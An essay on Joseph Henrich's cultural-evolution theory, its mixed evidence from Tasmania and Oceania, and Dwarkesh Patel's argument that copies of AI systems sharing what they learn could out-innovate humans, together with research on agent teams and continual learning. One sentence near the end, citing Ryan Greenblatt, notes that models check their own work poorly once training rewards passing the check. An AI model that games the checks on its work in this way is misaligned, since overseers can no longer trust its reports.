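# Joseph Henrich on the Dwarkesh Podcast and collective learning arguments about AGI

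## What did Henrich tell Patel about why humans succeeded?

Joseph Henrich is a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard University who studies cultural evolution, or how a population's skills, beliefs and institutions change as people copy some variants more than others. On 12 March 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation with him, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Most of it concerns prehistory and economic history, but Patel also asked what Henrich's theory implies for artificial intelligence. Patel's own argument about AI systems that share what they learn starts from Henrich's account of human success.

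Henrich thinks people spread across the planet because of cumulative culture, know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone, rather than because individual humans are clever, which is the usual explanation. Henrich made this case at length in the book *The Secret of Our Success*. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) reviewed the book and was sympathetic to its general view. Henrich calls a population of connected minds a "collective brain". Its size and how well its members are linked affect how fast it innovates.

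### Brains against know-how

Patel opened with a puzzle from ancient DNA. About 70,000 years ago, several human species lived in Eurasia, including Neanderthals and Denisovans. Then one group in the Near East, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people, expanded across the continent and left descendants everywhere. Patel asked what that group had figured out.

Henrich told Patel that the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals may have been less able individually. David Reich's genetics laboratory has found no obviously big genetic change in the expanding group, and Neanderthals had larger brains, which among primates usually go with better problem-solving. However, ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals in Europe lived in very small groups while the newcomers belonged to a larger population, so Henrich thinks the newcomers had the larger collective brain. He readily said he was guessing about what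 gave them the advantage, which may have been bows and arrows or institutions that kept scattered bands in touch. A single case with this many unknowns cannot establish that group size was decisive, but it does count against the assumption that the group with bigger brains wins.

The record is better for later expansions. The Inuit moved from northern Alaska to Greenland with dogs, sleds, whaling boats, bows, and customs that kept distant groups connected. They eventually wiped out the Dorset, who were in their way and had no bows. Henrich thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology. As the Dorset spread out, their languages diverged, groups lost contact with one another, and tools disappeared. Henrich sees this as a persistent problem for human societies, because people learn and marry locally and so drift apart unless some institution pulls them together.

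The stranded explorers are a cleaner comparison because they had the same kind of brain as the local foragers. European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years. In one Australian case, the explorers' camels escaped and did fine. Camels can smell water a mile away, and their guts detoxify their food. Henrich argues that humans have lost much of their ability to detoxify food because cooking and processing replaced it, and that they are now worse at it than chimpanzees. But starving explorers have only weeks or months. Their deaths show that a few intelligent adults cannot rebuild a local food culture in that time, but don't show how much the same adults could work out in twenty years.

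Bitter cassava shows how a culture can come to hold knowledge that none of its members understands. The root contains cyanide. Rinsing it makes it taste better and seem edible, but the poison still builds up over years of eating. South American populations developed a long processing routine that removes the danger. Patel asked how anyone could discover this routine by trial and error when skipping a step has no immediate visible effect. Henrich answered that nobody has to discover the whole routine at once. Even young children prefer to learn from healthier and more successful people. A household that happens to process its cassava more thoroughly will be healthier and raise more children, and neighbours who admire that household will copy many of its habits, including its recipes. When cassava reached Africa without the routine, people ate it badly processed and fell ill, as one would expect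 if the danger is hard to work out by reasoning.

Researchers have tested the "without understanding" part by asking people about their techniques. Hadza hunters in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of their bows from using them, but they did not understand the role of compression in the wood and had never tried other materials. When asked why they do things a certain way, people in such societies typically answer that it is the custom. Henrich agrees that once a technique is good, nearly any change makes it worse. Novelty still arises, much of it from mistakes in copying. A small advantage may take a thousand years to spread, while a large one may take only decades. Institutions can also change without planning. Henrich's example is a branch of Christianity that turned European families into small monogamous households, with social effects that nobody had designed.

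### Why other animals did not do it

Henrich argues that cumulative culture is rare, even though learning from others is useful, because it is hard to start. Copying helps only once there is a stock of knowledge to copy, but that stock grows only if animals copy. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and an animal can use it to work things out alone or to learn from others. When nobody knows much, there is little worth copying, so evolution favours animals that solve problems alone.

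How fast the environment changes also matters. In the mathematical models Henrich described to Patel, genes, individual learning and cultural learning compete. When the environment changes slowly, natural selection can encode the right behaviour in genes. When it changes very fast, the previous generation's knowledge is out of date and individuals do best by learning alone. Cultural learning has the advantage at speeds in between, when parents' knowledge is still good but genes cannot adapt quickly enough.

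Henrich proposes that human ancestors crossed the gap two or three million years ago, when the climate began to fluctuate more. They already had fairly large brains and hands free for tools. They may also have lived in large groups on the savanna for protection against predators, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody doing something worth copying. Henrich suggested groups of "maybe a few hundred individuals," but added that nobody is really sure. His account is plausible, but the interview gives little reason to prefer it to a rival explanation.

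The remarks on shrinking brains need the same caution. Henrich stated as fact that human brains have become smaller over the last 10,000 years, and concluded that people have been "getting dumber". He conjectured that this happened because, once a society stores enough knowledge, its members can specialise and trade, so no one person needs to know everything. He said that ants with specialised castes have smaller individual brains, and that humans might be turning into something similar. Patel countered with a result from Reich's laboratory that pointed to selection for greater intelligence in Europe over the same period. Henrich replied that the study had used a genetic score for education, and that sitting still and persisting also help people do well at school.

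Patel tested how far Henrich would play down the individual by raising Einstein, who made several major discoveries in one year. Henrich did not deny that people differ genetically in ways that matter for discovery. But he pointed out that Einstein belonged to a reading group that had worked through the main ideas behind special relativity, examined patents for synchronising trains, and had a near-rival in Henri Poincaré, who reached the same equation but read less into it. Patel then argued that ants farm, keep livestock and divide labour, yet no amount of collective learning will take them to the moon, or lead chimpanzees to the scientific method. Henrich conceded that this would need genes and culture to evolve together. His thesis is therefore narrower than the podcast's title suggests. It requires a roughly human kind of brain, and uses the collective brain to explain what groups of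 such brains achieve.

### The Tasmanian model

Henrich published the simplest formal version of the theory in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), to explain why Tasmania had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians seem to have once had some of the missing tools and lost them. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none after about 3,500 years ago.

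In the model, N people each have some level of skill at, say, making nets. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and copying goes wrong in two ways. The usual result falls short of the original by an amount α. Results also vary from learner to learner, with a spread β, so that now and then somebody ends up better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then

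Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where z̄ is average skill and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The formula is easier to read as a race between a head start and a loss. The best of N people stands, on average, β ln N above the group's mean, so a bigger group has a better expert. Everyone who copies that expert then typically loses α. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes with the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich chose for copying results. The curve has a longer tail on the lucky side, which wins back a little of the loss.

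If α is 6 and β is 1, average skill falls by about 0.8 each generation with 100 learners and rises by about 1.5 with 1,000. The break-even point is where ln N equals 6 − 0.577, or about 227 learners. For a harder skill, with α at 8, break-even is near 1,670. If the pool shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania after leaving out children and the old and allowing for a division of labour between the sexes, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly. The harder one goes from slow improvement to steady decay. That matches the pattern Henrich saw in the record, where stone tools became somewhat finer while more complicated equipment vanished. These values of α and β are illustrations, and nobody had measured them for Tasmanian crafts.

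Because N enters the equation through a logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β, whether from 100 people to 200 or from a million to two million. A larger β also helps skill increase. If everybody copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would never change.

### Does a larger population really do better?

People rely on inherited know-how whether or not this equation holds. But the claim that more connected minds make faster progress depends on the equation, or at least needs separate evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

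Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found support for Henrich's model in the Pacific. Earlier tests had used groups on continents, where nobody knew how much contact each group had with its neighbours. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they compared fishing and shellfish gear across ten island groups around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as sixteen, one for each working part. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. The sample is small, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Oceanian data support the model.

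In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of different sizes, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, summarises the task. Every group saw demonstrations of how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex one with a high reward and a greater risk of failure. Participants could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one.

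Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data behind this result and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. A later experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found that flight distance improved over the generations when participants had one earlier maker to learn from, but not when they had two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded participants' working memory. If so, access to more people helps only learners who can take in what those people offer, an ability the 2004 model assumes.

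The broadest criticism came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object that real foragers do not seek out the best practitioner in the population. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the majority, population size has no effect on skill. They also reject the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only type of artifact that Tasmanians certainly gave up, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues describe them as seaworthy. Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside another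 possible cause, and two supported the prediction.

The reply on copying is convincing. The 2004 paper already included learning from parents in its model. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, change slows in proportion, but the break-even population stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody learns from a more skilled outsider, and Henrich and colleagues cite fieldwork in which people learn first from their parents and later from better hunters or healers. They gave no full answer on Tasmania and left that case for a separate paper.

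The argument over the eight studies depends on what N means. In the theory, N is the number of people who share techniques, but most of the negative studies used census counts of groups that traded and intermarried with their neighbours. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as nine separate cultures. The counts were also doubtful. For the North Foothills Yokuts of California, for example, the source gave 360 people, while another gave 3,900. Henrich and colleagues add that several of the negative studies reused much the same data. These are good reasons to discount the null results, but the same problems would stop census figures from confirming the theory on a continent. The number of people who share techniques is also very hard to measure for societies that no longer exist.

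The results differ between food producers and foragers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard, a co-author of the critique, with Ruttle and colleagues, reports the predicted effect in 40 farming and herding societies: larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Among hunter-gatherers, according to the surveys that *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reviews, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population density does. Henrich's side can reply that foragers' networks reach far beyond the groups in the census. Vaesen and colleagues offer another explanation for the farming result: larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice and can master harder techniques, even though only part of the population learns smithing. Neither of the two supportive studies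 in their count had controlled for specialization.

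## Would AI copies that share what they learn form a superhuman collective brain?

In January 2025, two months before the interview, Patel based an argument about AI on Henrich's theory in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. The essay is about companies whose workers and managers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning here AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Patel thinks people who expect AGI pay too much attention to how clever each system will be, and that the bigger change would come from what a group of them could do because they are software. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

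### The automated firm

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can run many copies at once. An outstanding human engineer takes decades to train, but a company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies, all with the original's judgment and tacit knowledge, and spread the cost of training across them. It could also copy a whole team that works well together.

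Patel's running example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees and sees most of the company through filtered reports. Copies of an AI Sundar could review every code change and answer every customer. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would absorb what the copies learn and send out new specialised ones. Google would make these specialists by distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The copies might send back what they learn as written summaries, as internal states passed directly between models, or as edits to the weights. Patel thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, since one good strategic decision might be worth billions.

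Copying would also let whole firms evolve. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people. A successful firm made of software could make many near-identical copies of itself. Patel does not predict that one firm would take over the economy, because internal plans drift away from reality unless something outside the firm, such as profit and loss, corrects them.

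To explain why merging matters, Patel quotes *The WEIRDest People in the World*, in which Henrich attributes differences in innovation largely to how freely information spreads among "engaged minds". Patel adds that thousands of years of data suggest population size is the key input to new ideas. That claim is too strong, given the conflicting results from studies of Pacific toolkits, foragers and laboratory groups.

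### Henrich's reservations

In the interview, Patel asked Henrich to imagine AIs that could do anything a person can do at a computer, send each other brain states instead of words, and each take in the whole internet. Humans would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians. Patel asked whether Henrich therefore expected to be living in "the singularity", or runaway technological change, within ten years. Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain" but said he had no strong opinions. He spent most of his answer on things that human groups have and a society of copies might lack.

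Henrich first mentioned chance meetings. Researchers who tracked phones in Silicon Valley found that companies cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. He also thought that AIs might not make the copying mistakes that produce much human novelty. Patel replied that AIs could meet everybody at once, and that hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, is at some level no different from creativity. Henrich conceded that there might be a way to harness hallucination.

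The reply about meetings is incomplete. A chance meeting is useful partly because it connects people who would never have looked for each other, and an AI with access to everything still has to choose what to attend to. The reply about hallucination is better, but errors help only if something picks out the rare useful ones.

Henrich also worried that a system of AIs might be too uniform and face too few shocks. Wars, pandemics and bad weather keep hitting human societies and force new information into them. He doubted that an AI would have thought of the Church's marriage rules, which spread because of what they did to the societies that adopted them. Patel thought this helped his own case. The culture of a company like early SpaceX is hard to copy and fades as people leave. If the staff were AIs, the owner could store that culture exactly, run it a thousand times, and test it against teams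 with different cultures. Henrich liked the idea but said that a preserved culture might stop working a decade later because everything around it had changed, so he suggested keeping many different variants.

When Patel returned to AI near the end, the two agreed not to expect the largest effects from a lone superintelligence. They disagreed about what humans would still do. Henrich was most interested in AI as an aid to human groups, because humans care about things and want particular things invented, and he expected people to keep choosing the problems. Patel expected AIs to do everything unless progress stalls. Henrich replied that AIs might not be very good at finding problems, though he said he didn't know.

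### What exact copying does to the equation

Neither man applied the 2004 model to AI, but it gives a rough check on the argument. The figures below are only illustrative. In Henrich's published equation, α is the typical copying loss, β is the spread of results, and N is the number of learners.

Exact copying removes the variation between copies (β) along with the loss of skill in copying (α), so a million exact copies of an engineer do a lot of engineering, but none of them is better than the original.

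A company could get round this by having its copies try different things and then copying the best result exactly, which keeps β but removes α. With β at 1 and 1,000 learners, cutting α from 6 to 0 raises the gain per round from about 1.5 to 7.5. Keeping α at 6 and multiplying the number of learners by a thousand adds 6.9β, which raises the gain to about 8.4. Lossless copying therefore increases the gain nearly as much as having a thousand times more learners. A further thousandfold increase, from a million learners to a billion, adds another 6.9, which slightly less than doubles the gain.

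Making up for lost variety takes many more copies. If the copies are so alike that β falls by half, a population of 1,000 has to grow to about 1.8 million to compensate.

The equation also leaves out how long a round takes. In Tasmania a round was a human generation, while AI agents may finish one in hours, and that difference could outweigh everything else here. But a round can't finish until the learners know whose result is best. Although people can compare two nets in an afternoon, it may take years to tell whether a corporate strategy works. On such problems, an AI firm's rounds would be nearly as slow as a human firm's.

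### How alike are the copies?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same request usually word their answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers also differ in substance. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, drew 50 answers to each from every model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, so a firm that mixed models from several developers might gain less variety than it hoped.

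Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even when the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed really different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, and nobody knows how much more varied those would have been.

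When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably made them more diverse. Copies therefore seem to vary little by default, but that variation can be adjusted. Both papers study single answers to requests with no right answer, and agents that work on a problem for days have more opportunity to diverge.

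### How much should they share?

Patel also asked why the internet had not done more for innovation, despite connecting so many minds. Henrich agreed that it should have and said he had no full answer. He pointed to trust, which people seem to build face to face. Direct flights between two cities still increase the flow of ideas between them. Some research finds a larger effect where the cultures differ more, which is probably also where the two sides have the most to offer each other. Trust would be little obstacle between copies of one model, but they would also have less new information to exchange.

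Another possible reason, suggested by experiments, is that constant contact makes a group settle on an approach too early. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six invent virtual chemical compounds to find a remedy for a spreading virus. According to *Collective minds*, some groups worked as six throughout, while others worked as three pairs that swapped members twice. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that nobody in the fully connected groups reached the most complex innovations, compared with 58% in the partly connected ones. Pairs that cannot see each other's work try different approaches, and each swap then brings together discoveries that a single group would not have made.

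The same pattern has appeared in groups of language models. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had groups of models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones (water and fire give steam). Groups whose members' connections changed over time did better than groups in which everyone was always connected.

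In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), including Derex, searched for better sharing rules in a version of the same game. They used ten simulated players modelled on human behaviour, each able to take in at most 20 shared memories per step. The best rules took account of what each player already knew and raised the number of elements the group discovered by up to 37% over standard arrangements. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the timing and links the same but picked the shared memories at random.

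These results count against mega-Sundar as Patel first describes it, with every copy's experience flowing to the centre and back out in full, but not against AI firms in general. A company can change how its software shares information much more easily than it can reorganise 200,000 people. Patel partly concedes the point in a footnote, suggesting that AIs may do better to keep communicating in something like words, because having to compress a thought turns it into an insight.

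### What teams of agents have done

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether copies gain from talking to each other. They gave several copies of one model the same task and a shared folder, with no boss or assigned roles, and compared them with the same number of copies working alone. The main task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small grid games that come without instructions. Five communicating copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved as many games as 33 separate copies would have, and three did as well as 13.

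On one game, a single copy succeeded 9.4% of the time. Three independent attempts would include at least one success about 26% of the time, but teams of three won 90%. On another game, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five won 65% of the time. Teams also did better at a research task, writing the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the program down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best solo agent.

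Park and colleagues used rules to add the variety that Henrich said was missing. Each agent had to claim an approach that no other agent had taken. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep one meaningful variation of its own. The gains also depended on feedback. On a set of programming tasks where agents could not reliably rank half-finished solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the separate agents did better when computing time was limited.

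The games also bear on Patel's objection about ants and the moon. Part of Henrich's answer was that most human societies never reached the moon either, and that the ones that did first had to develop better standards of evidence, which are a product of cultural evolution. Teams of five Sonnet copies solved only four of the 25 games at all. Communication made a large difference on problems at the edge of what one copy could do, but the copies couldn't solve the other games however much they told each other. Those games took a better model, and a later one, GPT-6 Astra, now succeeds easily on the benchmark.

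Each of these teams also started from nothing, since Park and colleagues let no files or messages pass from one trial to the next, whereas Henrich's theory is about what builds up over generations. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that language models lack a culture of their own. Two projects from 2026 suggest that they can begin one. In *GlossoGen*, agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed them alone. Inheriting what one could not have invented is central to cumulative culture. In *TerraLingua*, populations of agents extended one another's creations and formed institutions, which Henrich had doubted AIs would think of. But this happened only with the right mix of pressure from the environment, limits on the agents' cognition and lasting shared records. Otherwise the societies collapsed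 or stopped developing, and adding more agents or using cleverer ones was not enough to prevent this. Both projects used artificial worlds, but they suggest that Karpathy's remark described how people were using models in 2025 more than a limit on the models.

By September 2026 Patel had a real example of the very large teams he had imagined. A system of 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The system took 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, Patel estimated that one person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to get through that many tokens. He was surprised that splitting the work among so many agents had not been more wasteful.

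Brown describes something more modest than the essay's perfect mind-melding. A model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI runs many agents side by side. Brown said this is less efficient than one long run because no single agent has all the context, and that the science on teams of this size is not yet very good.

Ramez Naam, a sceptic about agent swarms, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents mostly increases speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In Park and colleagues' games, the advantage of communicating was still growing at five agents, though they acknowledge that it may level off beyond that. The Navier–Stokes run cannot settle the question because it had no comparison group of 10,000 agents working separately. The agents may not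 have done all the work themselves, either. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of capitalising on leaked details of their research. If they are right, the proof still stands, but part of the credit belongs to human collective learning.

Agents have needed less human management than some experts expected. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers and researches management, had thought that people would have to design the structure of agent teams carefully, much as they would a company's. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong and that AI can also learn to organise work. But choosing the work is a separate task. People had put Navier–Stokes on a list of prize problems long before any agent worked on it, and mathematicians can check a proof. Mega-Sundar would have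 to decide which problems were worth solving, often with no comparable way to check the answer.

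## Why did Patel call continual learning the bottleneck, and is it still one?

A collective brain needs members who learn something worth passing on. A Tasmanian who found a better way to tie a net would still have known it the next morning and could have shown a neighbour. A language model normally can't retain what it learns this way, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. It can adapt within a session, which researchers call in-context learning, but the next session starts from the same trained model. A million copies working in different offices would each learn something useful every day and then lose it, so mega-Sundar, the central model in Patel's automated firm, would have little to merge. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, would let the copies keep what they learned.

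### Patel's case in June 2025

In a June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel said he had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These are short, self-contained text jobs that should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the tools didn't improve with use. A human editor notices what Patel and the audience like, thinks about what went wrong, and gets better. Patel believes people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence.

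Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead dismissed each pupil at the first mistake and wrote better instructions for the next one, who had never held a saxophone, nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He thinks people who keep rewriting a prompt are teaching in much the same way.

He also considered two other ways to teach a model. The first is to carry a session forward as a summary. Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft himself, their suggestions for the next ones became good. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compresses long sessions into summaries, but Patel found that it often undid an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. The second is reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which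 adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well on practice tasks. Somebody has to build those tasks and a way of scoring them for each part of a job, and Patel's editors became very good without them.

Patel therefore guessed, without a calculation, that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped completely. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who thought companies could still automate white-collar work by collecting data on each task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

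The saxophone analogy makes office work look harder to teach than it is, because playing is a bodily skill that words barely convey, while much of what an editor knows could go into a style guide. Patel gave a better example in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a lab could easily train a model for it. Patel argued that training one wouldn't be worth the trouble, because the pipeline would fit one laboratory's way of preparing slides and the biologist's next small task would need another pipeline.

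### Ways to keep what a copy learns

The simplest way for a model to keep its experience is never to end the session. The model then has everything word for word, and it can learn from very few examples. The main drawback is the memory required, because the model stores the results of its internal calculations for every token it has read. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published on 26 June 2026, Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space of the model's weights, and every user would need a separate store. Training leaves only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of training text, about 35 million times less.

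This might be feasible for a job done in text. Patel estimates elsewhere that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, so six months at work, or roughly 1,000 hours, comes to about two million words. He estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours would need a billion tokens and, at Llama's rate, 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress this store, but the calculation suggests why Patel's favourite example, the video editor, is such a hard case. Long context also does little to help copies pool what they learn, since joining the histories of a thousand copies makes a history a thousand times as long.

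Written notes are much cheaper. Any copy of the model can read them, and people can correct them, but they leave out whatever the writer could not put into words or did not think to mention. Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark that the data company Snorkel AI helped develop, measures how much agents gain from experience. It runs each system twice, once letting it keep what it has learned and once resetting it between tasks, and counts the difference between the two scores as the gain. Without this comparison, a more capable model would look like a better learner even if it learned nothing. The best systems at launch reached about 25% on a normalised scale. Leaving past work in the context beat purpose-built memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much for a third of the gain.

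*ContinualSkillBench* tested agents that build a library of skills as they work. It covers five fields, each with 100 linked tasks that get progressively harder, so a skill from one task can help with a later one. Doing the tasks in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely by model and field.

Patel's team now uses an AI agent that relies on written notes for some of its editing. In a sponsor's message for a September 2026 episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel describes the agent, Grok Bot, which reads the transcript of a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences, and suggests edits and clips. He had earlier rated models five out of ten at jobs that included picking clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and he still has human editors, but the agent seems to use the file to do part of a job for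 which he had thought written instructions inadequate.

Periodic retraining puts lessons into the weights, so every copy of the model gets them at once. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests changes to code, already does this. According to Patel's late-June Dwarkesh Podcast essay, it learns from which edits programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. This works because every request trains the model on the same narrow objective. Such retraining keeps what users have in common but mostly loses what is specific to one of them, so one laboratory's slides would have little effect among 400 million requests. Customers may also object to a shared model learning from their private work.

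In the December Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel reports that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested a version with more room for specialists. Agents with the same basic reasoning ability would start with the knowledge for particular jobs, learn on those jobs, and send the results to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb them in batches through distillation. The scheme would keep skills without storing every session, but it would lose anything that did not show in the agents' outputs, and each batch would need another round of training.

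Patel expects diminishing returns as more copies learn. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had all missed. This resembles the logarithm in Henrich's equation, where each doubling of the population adds the same amount, but here the returns diminish because the copies learn the same lessons. They would probably diminish sooner if the copies thought alike.

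### Changing the weights without wrecking them

Retraining and the hive mind both face catastrophic forgetting, where training a neural network on something new damages its existing abilities. The same weights support many abilities, so changing them for one job can spoil others. A crude method would train the model to predict the full transcript of a working session. Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping a few insights rather than memorising every day of it.

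Much of the recent work uses on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model with the whole session in its context and the student is the same model without it. The student generates its own attempt at a task, and training adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. After enough training, the student should act as if it remembered the session. The method needs no outside judge, and it gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. However, it can only pass on what the teacher learned in context.

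*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages. The researchers trained a model on coding problems, then checked how well it still followed instructions, handled difficult chat requests and answered knowledge questions. It learned the new task and lost less of these abilities than it did under GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and had the best overall balance of learning and forgetting. Training the student on the teacher's finished answers taught it less and made it forget more. This matters for Millidge's hive mind because training on finished answers is the usual way to distil one model into another.

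Shenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to absorbing new bodies of knowledge in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). A later paper, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), argues that the method has limits when a model has to learn one thing after another. Another, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), links the method's failures to "forking suppression", in which a model loses some of the points where its reasoning would branch into another approach. A plausible reason is that a teacher model that has already seen the answer doesn't need to explore. Pooling this way could therefore remove some of the variety among the copies that makes pooling worthwhile.

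In his late-June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds a more speculative idea that he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of the work it has seen and practise in it, using a lot of computation to make up for scarce experience. EfficientZero has done this with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had also played for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

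Companies have formed around the problem too. The founders of Engram, a start-up that trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights, describe their models as "always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His company, Oak Lab, wants to build a trillion-parameter model that never stops learning, but has not done so yet.

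### Do models need to learn like employees?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's June 2025 essay that models' learning differs from human learning in degree. People at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can do the same. Models are worse at checking their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing the check, and they improve less from a given amount of experience (lower sample efficiency). Greenblatt thought models were getting better at both. He also suspected that plain fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

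Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 times as many. If an AI could learn as much as a person from each experience, using the same amount of computation, a single training run could give one model thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concluded that such an AI would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He expected developers to get there less elegantly, either through less efficient learning with far more data and many practice environments, or by using more computation for each experience.

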